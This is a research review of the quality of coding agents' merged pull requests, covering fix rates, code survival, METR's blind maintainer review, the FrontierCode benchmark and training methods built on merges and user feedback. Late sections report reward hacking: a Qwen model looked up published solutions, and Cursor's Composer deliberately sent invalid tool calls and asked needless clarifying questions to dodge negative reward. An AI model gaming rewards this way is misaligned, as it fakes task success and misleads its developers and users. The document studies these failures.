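If a merged change is faulty, someone may have to repair it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for such repairs in repositories with at least 500 stars, using AIDev data up to July 2025. For each merge, they first searched for pull requests labelled as fixes in AIDev that were merged into the same repository within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. They ignored files that change very often, such as changelogs.

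Of the 4,505 agent merges with a full 30 days of data, 22.9% had at least one such candidate, meaning that someone fixed something in the same files within a month. The researchers then used a language model to judge whether each candidate repaired the specific change made by the earlier pull request. A person checked 60 of the candidates the model had accepted and agreed with 54. Of the agent merges, 4.5% had a verified fix, so about four-fifths of those with a candidate had none.

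To compare agents with people, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues limited both groups to the same period, ending on 28 June 2025. Verified fixes followed 74 of 2,012 agent merges (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 human merges (2.34%). They then calculated a Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, which compares agents with people inside each repository before combining the results:

OR = Σ (a_i d_i / n_i) ÷ Σ (b_i c_i / n_i).

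When merges are grouped by repository, the odds that a fix followed were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Without the grouping, the odds ratio is almost the same, at about 1.6, so differences between repositories don't explain this gap, though they did explain the gaps in some of the merge rates.

The absolute difference is small, at about 13 more fixes per 1,000 merges for agents than for humans, and it may be exaggerated. The search for fixes covered only pull requests in AIDev, which has about eight human pull requests per repository over six months. Projects this popular probably had many more. People wrote 89% of the verified fixes to human merges but only 27% of those to agent merges, so the missing pull requests would hide a larger share of the fixes to human merges.

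Codex had the highest rate of verified fixes, at 5.5%, and the highest merge rate in the popular repositories. These rates aren't adjusted for repository, but they give no sign that the agent with the highest merge rate has the lowest rate of fixes. Within a repository, merged pull requests with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Those with more review comments also needed fixes more often, presumably because difficult changes lead to both.

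Mazloomzadeh and colleagues got a different result with another method, which starts from commits that fixed bugs and traces each bug back to the commit that introduced it. Merged human pull requests contained bug-introducing commits slightly more often than merged agent ones, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Tracing bugs this way is error-prone. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites research in which changing how SZZ, a well-known tracing method, compares two versions of a file altered the result for 6% to 13% of bug fixes.

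Neither result is evidence that agents introduce far more or far fewer bugs than people do. Both results leave out faults that nobody found or repaired.

### Why correct code changes

A broader approach is to measure how much merged code changes later, for any reason. But developers also change code that works, for example to add features, rename variables, reformat files, adapt to a new library version, or remove something the project no longer offers.

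*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) classified the commits that modified merged code in 215 repositories. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5% of those that changed people's. Improvements and new features were slightly more common, at 38.3% for agents' code and 35.4% for people's. Some of the bug fixes may have addressed problems elsewhere and changed the merged code only incidentally.

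Code can also survive because nobody has noticed that it is wrong. The faulty comparison in wavesurfer.js would count as stable for as long as it stayed in the file.

A revert, which undoes a merged change, would be more specific evidence of a problem than an edit, although projects also revert working code, for instance because it conflicts with something else. Rahman and colleagues describe an often-cited analysis by the software analytics company GitClear, which examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and found a rise in the share that developers reverted or updated within two weeks. The analysis can't show how often projects revert agents' merged work, because it combines reverts with ordinary edits and its data end before agents were opening pull requests in large numbers.

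### How long agents' code lasts

Popescu and colleagues compared 1,560 commits from each of five agents with the same number from people, all from pull requests merged in summer 2025. They checked the code after three days, one week and three weeks. The survival rate is the share of added lines that remain unchanged, and even renaming a variable counts as a change. Churn measures how much of the code in the affected files is new or different.

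Nearly half of the human commits still had all their added lines after three days, a higher share than for any agent. Agents' commits also had more churn and slightly more deletions. The differences were statistically significant but small, with an absolute Cliff's δ between 0.05 and 0.14 for survival.

Popescu and colleagues didn't establish why the code had changed. They also measured changes from the agent's first commit that contained code, before any review. Corrections that the agent made while the pull request was still open could therefore count as instability, even if the code never changed after the merge.

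In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 pull requests, from the merge until the end of 2025, and compared agents with people in the same repositories. They report a hazard ratio of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93), which means that agents' lines were about 17% less likely than people's to be modified at any given moment, and so tended to last longer. The ratio was 0.76 for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code together, while Devin's code didn't differ significantly from people's.

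This calculation gives every pull request the same weight. If every line counts equally, the differences are no longer significant, because a few huge pull requests dominate. One Devin pull request supplied 41.6% of all Devin's lines. With pull requests weighted equally, developers had modified 38.0% of Devin's lines and 34.5% of people's by the end of the study. With lines weighted equally, the figures were 23.6% for Devin and 30.1% for people.

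The labels are also imperfect, because a pull request attributed to an agent may contain code written by a person. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged agent pull requests and found that the agent had written all the substantive code in 67% of them, the agent and a person had both contributed in 22%, and a person had written all of it in 6%.

In their November 2026 follow-up, Rahman and colleagues tested how much such choices affect the result. They analysed the same set of merges in 88 ways, varying how they tracked lines, what they counted as a modification and how they estimated uncertainty. Code from the four agents other than Devin outlasted human-written code in more of these analyses than would be expected by chance.

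The evidence that Devin's code changed sooner than people's depended on treating lines from the same repository as independent. They often aren't, since a developer who reformats a file can change thousands of lines with one decision. When each line counted as separate evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed Devin's code changing sooner. After Rahman and colleagues allowed for the links between lines in a repository, only three did, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

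Findings about why code was changed depend just as much on the method. Rahman and colleagues report that Xia and Miller followed code in 182 repositories until May 2026 and found that agents' lines disappeared or changed about as fast as people's but received more bug fixes (hazard ratio 1.49). When Rahman and colleagues applied that design to their own data, the result for bug fixes depended on how they classified the commits. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgement (κ = 0.38), while language models agreed with it about as well as two people agree with each other (κ around 0.7). One keyword rule searched for "auth" and so also matched the "Co-authored-by" line, which often credits an agent.

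## Do maintainers catch what automated tests miss?

Tracking merged code takes months, and the results depend heavily on how researchers define a fault. A quicker method is to give maintainers patches that have already passed automated tests and ask which ones they would merge. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published such an experiment in March 2026.

### METR's blind review

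The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 past issues from 12 open source projects. An agent receives the code from before the issue was fixed and writes a patch, which an automated grader then tests. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of these projects: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the issues. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

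METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the repositories on GitHub and asked the maintainers to review them as they would any pull request. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason. They were paid hourly, plus a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. Nobody told them which patches came from a model, although they may have guessed some from the code's style or by remembering the project's own fix.

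Whether a patch is accepted can depend on who reviews it as well as on its content. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had once merged. The maintainers accepted only 32 of them (68%).

METR therefore reports the models' results relative to this baseline:

adjusted acceptance = share accepted ÷ 0.68.

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted acceptance is 50%, meaning that they accept its patches half as often as human patches that a project had already merged. The automated score needs no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

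Dividing by 0.68 corrects for good patches that reviewers reject, but not for bad patches that they accept. If a share q of a model's patches is fit to merge, and reviewers accept 68% of those and a share f of the rest, they accept 0.68q + f(1 − q) of all patches. If f is zero, as in the example, an acceptance rate of 34% means that q is 50%. If f is 10%, the same acceptance rate means that q is (0.34 − 0.10) ÷ (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%.

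The baseline is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted figure in the example between 43% and 63%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

### What the maintainers refused

The models' adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below their automated score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Both figures assume that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests.

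Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. So maintainers rejected around 60% of the patches that had passed, or about 40% after the adjustment. METR summarises the adjusted figure as roughly half.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Other patches solved the issue but broke other code, and some contained bugs or didn't solve the issue, even though they had passed tests meant to check that they did. More thorough tests could have caught many of these faults in behaviour, but no test of behaviour can detect that a working patch is hard to read.

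The mix of problems changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed and still failed at the core task. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches only slightly more often than 3.7 Sonnet's, but fewer of Opus 4's failed the tests and more had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. A benchmark that reports only test results would leave out much of this progress, as well as the faults in patches that pass.

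METR also converted the scores to time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. The exact lengths are unreliable because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, but the large difference between them is the most robust part of the analysis.

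### How far the experiment reaches

The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so the difference between their gaps could be due to one reviewer being stricter than the other. Seeing the same issue repeatedly didn't seem to affect the maintainers' judgments. They reviewed the patches in waves, with each issue appearing at most once per wave, and were no harsher or more lenient in later waves.

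The reviews were less realistic in two ways. The maintainers had no continuous integration, because the checks wouldn't run on such old versions of the code. This may have made acceptance harder, since in ordinary work a failed style check might have led the agent to tidy its patch before any person saw it. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made acceptance easier.

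The agents also had only one attempt. A request for changes counted as a rejection, although on GitHub it often leads to a revision that gets merged. The human patches had an advantage because the developers could revise them before the original merge. METR says better prompting or feedback might fix many of the problems, and it doesn't present the results as a limit on what the models can do.

The results also don't cover the models of late 2026, since the newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. Maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score, but that difference (standard error 5.5) isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) if the comparison includes only models that led the field when they were released. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the automated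 score. These results can't show whether the gap has since grown or closed.

### Turning a maintainer's standards into a benchmark

Asking maintainers to review every new model's patches would be slow and expensive. For FrontierCode, a benchmark that Cognition launched on 8 June 2026, maintainers write down their standards once so that a program can apply them repeatedly. Cognition sells Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents.

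Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe 150 tasks from 36 open source repositories. More than 20 maintainers wrote them, spending over 40 hours on each. The agent receives a short description and the project's general guidelines, and has to infer the rest from the code, as a human contributor would. The program then checks its patch in several ways:

- **Behaviour:** It runs hidden tests on the patch. For open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests, or the code around them, to details such as the function names that the agent chose.
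- **Build and style:** It runs the project's own commands for building the code and checking its format.
- **The agent's tests:** To show that they detect the problem, these must fail on the original code.
- **Scope:** It checks which files the agent changed and how many lines. A language model can also check that the edits stay within a certain function.
- **Quality:** A language model reads the patch and grades it against the maintainer's written criteria, for example on readability or the project's conventions.

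Many of the merged performance fixes that Qi and colleagues re-ran would have failed the third check, because their tests also passed on the old code.

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker, which a patch must meet to be merged, or a non-blocker, which affects only the quality score. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of the total weight carried by the criteria it meets.

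One task asks the agent to write a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning in a C++ program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the program's error output. The user sees the correct text today, but if someone later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its messages, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

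A maintainer will notice this kind of problem even when tests of the code's output miss it, though another maintainer of the same project might judge it differently. FrontierCode applies one agreed judgement to every patch, so the standard doesn't vary between reviews, but it is still subjective.

Lu and colleagues check each task's grading for mistakes before using the task. The maintainer tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, and also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether the grading program wrongly rejects it. The maintainer writes four more solutions of varying quality to check that the scores separate them, and other reviewers then examine the task. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but describe it in one place as fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro and in another as fewer misclassifications of any kind.

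Outsiders can't easily check either claim, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from learning the answers. Lu and colleagues also don't report an experiment like METR's, in which a second maintainer reviews the passing patches without knowing their scores. Such an experiment would show how often projects would accept patches that pass FrontierCode.

### FrontierCode scores since June 2026

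At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. On the hardest 50, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. These scores are now out of date because both the models and the benchmark have changed.

In FrontierCode 1.1, runs score zero if Cognition flags them for unfair use of the internet, such as looking up a solution. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has a page on the benchmark, *FrontierCode 1.1*, but its results come from Cognition's own leaderboard, so they aren't independent confirmation. The page labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

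Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced the current version on 27 October 2026, with larger tasks from more repositories and 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the prompt doesn't state but a careful programmer would infer. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent has to fix both.

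| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

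The two leading models lost about 10 points between versions, while the others lost 19 to 27. The drops may have been caused by stricter standards or by larger tasks, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1.

Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, but a patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for quality. At least 45.5% of its patches must therefore clear every blocker, and the score doesn't measure the share that maintainers would merge.

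OpenAI released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Sol came within half a percentage point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost per task. The article gives neither model's score, so it doesn't show whether either has overtaken Opus 5.5.

In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition says that its audits often found unhandled edge cases in the merged code, and in one case a security vulnerability, which it reported to the project. A reference solution may also differ for other reasons, such as a change to the task, so the 80% isn't an error rate. Still, these findings suggest that many hours of further review can find problems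 in code that a well-run project has already accepted.

Silas Alberti, one of FrontierCode's creators, doesn't rely on benchmarks alone. He says "we trust no eval" in *Working at the frontier*, Anthropic's promotional article about Cognition's use of Claude. Cognition's engineers use each new model for a day of real work and judge it by whether they would keep the code.

### Tests that reject correct code

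Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited SWE-bench tests in 2026 and found some that do this. An agent can then solve the issue and still receive a zero.

The way developers build these benchmarks helps explain the problem. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a benchmark whose tasks come from pairs of consecutive commits. Scale keeps a pair if the newer commit fixes a bug or adds a feature, and if its new tests fail on the old code and pass on the new. The tests therefore fit the solution the project chose, and may depend on details missing from the issue. Lu and colleagues cite a function's name and the exact wording of an error message as examples. Scale tries to prevent this by having people check the tests and write out the requirements, including the names the tests require where necessary.

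METR's main analysis assumes that SWE-bench Verified's tests never reject a valid patch. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. Correcting for that rate barely changes the results. But 27 issues is a small sample, and METR didn't choose the patches at random. Even in a random sample, one error in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

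If maintainers accepted 19% of the patches that failed the tests, that would still not close the gap between their acceptance rate and the automated score. About 42 of every 100 patches in the experiment failed, so maintainers would have accepted roughly eight of those. Total acceptance would rise from about 23% to 31% before the adjustment and from 33% to about 45% after it, still some 12 points below the automated score. For a training reward, individual errors matter as well as the average, because each correct patch that fails the tests penalises the model for a correct solution.

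### What careful review adds, and why quick merges differ

The maintainers' decisions contain information that the test results don't. Without being told who wrote each patch, they accepted 68% of the human patches but only about 40% of the models' patches that had passed the same tests. If they had decided at random, the two rates should have been about the same. Some of the difference may come from maintainers recognising fixes their project had already merged, but this wouldn't explain the specific bugs they found in the models' code.

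A single decision is much less reliable than the average of many. The 68% figure means that a second review of the same patch reversed the first in about a third of cases. Standards may have changed between reviews, and the later reviewer didn't have the original discussion or test results. The disagreements were also mostly minor, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to a mergeable change. But a merge decision is all or nothing, so a small objection can lead to a rejection.

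Every human patch in the experiment had already been merged, so the results can't show how often a second reviewer would accept a patch that the first had refused. Measuring how noisy merge decisions are would require independent reviews of both accepted and refused patches.

Merges on GitHub often happen without this kind of review. METR's maintainers had not asked for the patches, earned nothing by accepting them and had to give a reason for each refusal. An operator merging their own agent's work has a stake in the result and may not look closely. An operator who accepts every patch would make the same decision each time they saw the same one, but their decisions would provide no information about the code.

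The AIDev subset's merge rate of 71.5% is therefore consistent with the maintainers' much lower acceptance of patches in the experiment. The 71.5% includes self-merges and changes that someone corrected during review, and it covers everything from spelling fixes to new features. METR measured whether an independent maintainer would accept an agent's first attempt at fixing an issue. GitHub's merge records can't show this unless someone separates out the pull requests that had such a review.

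## How are merged changes and user acceptance used to train coding models?

Developers already train coding models on merged pull requests, although GitHub's merge records mix careful reviews with quick self-merges. Most published methods use changes that people merged earlier as examples, reference answers or sources of tests. In these methods, nobody decides whether to merge the model's own work. The table lists five uses.

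| Use | Input | What training increases | What the merge contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A problem description and the old code | The probability of writing the merged change | Selects the examples |
| Similarity reward | An issue and the relevant files | The likeness of the model's patch to the merged one | Supplies the reference answer |
| Test-graded tasks | An issue and a working copy of the repository | The share of attempts that pass the tests | Supplies the task, the tests and a known solution |
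| Merged against rejected | Changes with known outcomes | The gap in score between merged and rejected changes | Supplies the label |
| Live outcomes | Requests from current users | Responses that users keep or accept | Could be the reward itself |

### Imitating merged changes

Imitation treats a merged pull request as a worked example. If x is the problem with the old code, and y₁ to y_T are the tokens (short pieces of text) in the merged change, training maximizes

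log P(y | x) = Σ log P(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}).

The model learns to predict each token of a change that people accepted, and nobody scores the changes it would write itself.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, started with 16.4 million pull requests from 274,000 repositories and discarded most of them. About 38% changed no core source file, 25% appeared to come from bots, 24.5% were unmerged or not approved, and 14% had an empty file or change. These groups overlap, and 18.6% passed every filter. The researchers then removed pull requests that changed more than five core files, applied length limits and kept at most 2,000 from any repository. This left 2.02 million pull requests in 12 programming languages. They also excluded every repository in SWE-bench so that the model couldn't learn the benchmark's answers.

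Zhu and colleagues rewrote each change as Search/Replace blocks, which quote the shortest piece of old code that identifies the place to edit, followed by its replacement. A standard diff locates an edit by line number, which a language model easily gets wrong. They kept an example only if applying its blocks to the old files reproduced the new files exactly. They also added the text of linked issues, because many descriptions contain little more than "Fixes #123".

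The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, first trained on 17.7 billion tokens of this data, then on 75,082 shorter exercises in choosing files, finding the relevant code and writing a patch. Some exercises included irrelevant files that another model had selected, to teach Qwen to leave such files alone.

The finished model solved 30.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The same base model solved 17.6% when trained on the exercises alone, and 20.4% when trained on them and a similar amount of GitHub data prepared more conventionally. In a smaller run on Python code, Zhu and colleagues got 27.8% with their full method, 25.7% without the linked issues and 24.4% with standard diffs.

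These comparisons show that pull requests are useful training data and that how they are prepared affects the results. They don't show how much the merge filter contributed, because no training run added the rejected pull requests back. The filter also treats all merges alike, so a pull request that its author merged after four minutes counts as much as one that two maintainers revised for a week.

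Training a model to imitate merged changes avoids crediting an agent for a reviewer's work. The model learns to reproduce the complete change, including any missing tests that a reviewer added before the merge.

### Rewarding similarity to the merged patch

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own patches and a program scores them. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, a project from Meta, used the merged patch as the answer key. They collected GitHub activity from January 2015 to August 2024, kept only merged pull requests, and chose those that fixed a bug described in a linked issue. The reward for a model's answer is

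R = −1 if its format is wrong,
R = similarity(model's patch, merged patch) otherwise.

The similarity comes from SequenceMatcher, a standard Python tool for comparing text. It finds the longest stretch that two texts share, then searches for further matches on either side. If the matching stretches contain M characters and the two texts contain T characters in total, the similarity is 2M ÷ T, which runs from 0 to 1.

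Suppose an issue reports that a function for averaging a list `xs` crashes when the list is empty, and asks for it to return 0. The merged patch adds this line before the calculation:

`if not xs: return 0`

A model could instead change the calculation so that it never divides by zero:

`return sum(xs) / max(len(xs), 1)`

Both versions return 0 for an empty list and the correct average for any other. But the only matching text is "return" and the space after it, seven characters out of 19 in the first line and 32 in the second, so the correct fix scores 2 × 7 ÷ 51, or 0.27. Another attempt, `if not xs: return 1`, gives the wrong answer but differs from the merged line in only one character, so it scores 36 ÷ 38, or 0.95. Comparing full patches, with their unchanged surrounding lines, would bring the scores closer together without changing their order.

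SWE-RL compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same issue. If these were the only two attempts, the average would be 0.61, and training would make the correct fix less likely and the wrong one more likely. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage solutions that work equally well but look different.

The method still improved the model, presumably because patches that resemble the merged one are more often correct. Given the correct files and a single attempt, the trained model repaired 34.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 29.6% for a version trained by imitation on the same pull requests and other data. The full system reached 41.0% by generating 500 patches for each issue and using tests to choose among them. Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, but the average reward stayed near zero throughout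 training because the model rarely reproduced a real patch exactly.

A language model can judge whether two patches do the same thing, which should help with fixes like the one above. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports better code repair when rewards are based on this judgment rather than on textual similarity. It also reports that textual similarity scores below 0.5 tend to give unreliable guidance, and the correct fix in the example would score that low.

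### Turning merged pull requests into test-graded tasks

Running the code removes the need to compare it with the merged patch. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes the procedure. A program takes a merged pull request that has a linked issue and separates its tests from its fix. It then restores the repository to its state before the change and builds an environment where the code can run. As in SWE-Bench Pro, the tests must fail on the old code and pass with the merged fix.

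The model then receives the issue and the old repository, and writes its own patch. *Li²SAO* (2026) gives the usual reward:

r = 1 if all the tests that the fix should repair now pass, and all the tests that passed before still pass,
r = 0 otherwise.

Both fixes for the averaging function would score 1 on a test that expects 0 for an empty list. The problem comes from a merged change, which shows that a solution exists, but the project's maintainers don't decide whether the model's patch succeeds.

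Basing rewards on code execution is the standard approach for tasks with runnable code. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends it wherever tests are available, and *Kimi-Dev* (2025) used only the final test result as the reward. *Kimi-Dev* also trained its model to write tests, rewarding those that failed on the faulty code and passed after the reference fix was applied.

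A merged pull request doesn't always make a fair task. The Qwen Team found issues that consisted of a few words or referred to private Slack discussions. Some tests checked behaviour unrelated to the issue, and others required the model to reproduce a spelling mistake from the original code. The team built an agent to identify such tasks. Training on the filtered set improved results on two SWE-bench variants but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

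The merged fix is also usually public, so a model can sometimes look it up. In 4.3% of one Qwen model's training runs, it retrieved material containing a solution. It passed the tests in 72% of those runs, compared with 60% of all runs. The team training it added a quality judge and a monitor that watches the agent's actions. Across three SWE-bench variants, the share of tasks the model solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share it solved without cheating rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. If both shares are of the same total, its combined score fell from about 69% to 61%.

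### Learning from merged and rejected changes

None of these methods learns from a maintainer's refusal. To do so, a developer can train a second model, called a reward model, to score merged changes above rejected ones. With a merged change y⁺ and a rejected change y⁻ for the same task x, training reduces

−log σ(s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻)),

where s is the reward model's score and σ converts the difference into a probability. Alternatively, the reward model can estimate the probability of a merge for one change at a time. Either version could then score new patches without waiting for a maintainer.

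Pairs of merged and rejected changes are most informative when both address the same task, but most tasks on GitHub don't produce one of each. Even when they do, the code may not explain the outcome. For example, Devin and a developer proposed deleting the same two lines in crewAI, and only the developer's version was merged. A reward model trained on this pair would receive identical code for the merged and rejected examples.

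*Themis* (2026) describes reward models trained on more than 350,000 preference pairs, drawn partly from GitHub commits. Each commit changed one file for one purpose, which makes it clearer why one version is better. In the pairs from commits, the preferred version is presumably the code after the commit. These pairs show that a developer thought a change was an improvement, but not that a maintainer chose it over another proposal.

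Predicting merges seems easier. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026), Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues trained models to predict merges from information available when a pull request opens. Their best models had F1 scores above 0.95. F1 combines the share of predicted merges that are correct with the share of actual merges that the model predicts. But a model that always predicts a merge has an F1 of 2p ÷ (1 + p), where p is the share of pull requests that are merged. That is 0.83 at the AIDev subset's merge rate of 71.5%, and 0.95 at 90%.

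The strongest predictors included the clarity of the text and the pull request's metadata. A model that uses these can help a maintainer decide what to read first, and Pansuriya and colleagues recommend using such models only as advice. If the same model were used as a reward, it could favour a well-written description regardless of the code.

A predictor may also learn which repositories tend to merge pull requests. Qi and colleagues contrast two performance fixes by Copilot that nobody discussed. In a repository called portfolio, Copilot replaced one web API query with another, and the owner merged the fix after 18 minutes. In Nu, a pull request that divided large terrains into smaller pieces was closed unmerged after seven days. Portfolio had merged seven of its eight other closed agent pull requests, and Nu had merged only two of 14. A model could predict both outcomes from these merge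 rates alone.

### A critic trained on merges

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to using agents' merge outcomes as a training signal. They trained a small language model, called a critic, on conversations between people and the open source agent OpenHands. They split 38,241 conversations into 151,837 segments, each with one user request and the agent's work on it. Only 6% of the segments had a known merge outcome. To make use of the rest, they also trained the critic to predict 24 features of the conversation, such as insufficient testing or user frustration, which another language model had labelled.

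A critic's AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A critic trained only on benchmark tasks had an AUC of 0.48 for merges, no better than guessing. Training on merge outcomes raised this to 0.64. The two critics' F1 scores were almost identical, at 0.85 and 0.86, because F1 is not very informative when most outcomes are merges.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the critic could pick a correct patch from eight attempts at a SWE-bench task. They used 148 tasks on which some attempts had passed the tests and others had failed. A critic trained only to predict merges did no better than random choice: it picked a passing patch 57.1% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random choice. When the critic also learned the 24 features, it succeeded 72.1% of the time.

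Wang and colleagues also used the critic to choose examples for another model to imitate. That model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.6% to 47.8%, a difference of six tasks that could easily be due to chance. They suggest that the critic could also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, but they don't report trying this.

### Rewarding Composer for users' responses

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its model Composer on the responses of real users as they use it. Composer edits files and runs commands at a user's request. The 2026 post *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Cursor uses this method because simulated tasks can reproduce a programmer's computer quite well but not the programmer. Cursor first used the method for Tab, its code-completion model.

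Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer. Cursor gathers billions of tokens of these interactions, converts the responses into rewards and uses them to adjust the model's weights. It then runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check for serious declines in performance. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users and starts again. The cycle takes about five hours.

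The speed keeps the training data current. Reinforcement learning works best with feedback on the version being trained, since feedback on an older version may concern behavior the model no longer shows. Even with current data, Jackson and colleagues describe the reward as noisy and say progress requires large batches.

They report three results from an experiment that compared versions of Composer 1.5 among users:

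- The agent's edits remained in the codebase 2.28% more often.
- Users sent a dissatisfied follow-up message 3.13% less often.
- The model's response time fell by 10.3%.

These are Cursor's own figures, and the post doesn't give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error. If the first figure is a relative change and users had kept 80% of edits before, they would now keep about 81.8%. Faster responses could account for part of the improvement in users' reactions. The post doesn't give the reward formula, so it's unclear how much each kind of user reaction counts.

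Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so those examples received no negative reward. Composer learned to send invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, probably because training made failed attempts with valid calls less likely but didn't do the same for invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

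*Li²SAO* also excludes failed runs from training, but only those that never produced a valid record of the agent's work, for example because the test environment couldn't start. This is safe as long as the model can't cause such failures, whereas Composer could cause the failures that Cursor excluded.

The other problem was that Composer learned to ask needless clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it asked the user a question when an edit was risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward function didn't discourage excessive questions, so the model would have kept making fewer edits. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward function to stabilise it, though the post doesn't describe the change.

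Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a benchmark, because people who want a task finished will object. But users can only object to failures they notice, and someone who answers an unnecessary question may not realise that the model is avoiding the task. Cursor found this problem by monitoring the model's behaviour.

### Learning from recorded reactions

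A company can also learn from users' reactions without making them the reward. Microsoft did this for the short code suggestions that GitHub Copilot shows while someone types. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by Microsoft's AI and VS Code teams, describes a reward of 0 or 1 from a language model that grades each suggestion, along with some fixed checks. The teams compared the grader's decisions with developers' decisions to accept or dismiss suggestions, and had an agent revise the grader's instructions to reduce the disagreements. After 24 rounds, wrongly rejected suggestions had fallen by 8.4% and wrongly approved ones by 1.1%, measured on the same examples used for the revisions.

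Live users then helped decide which version to release. The final model and its new editor settings reduced dismissed suggestions per user by 10.06%, although this result wasn't significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. When Microsoft kept the model the same in a separate test and only stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing, dismissals fell by 22.4%. Users' reactions therefore depend on the editor as well as the model, so training directly on those reactions could reward the model for a change in the interface.

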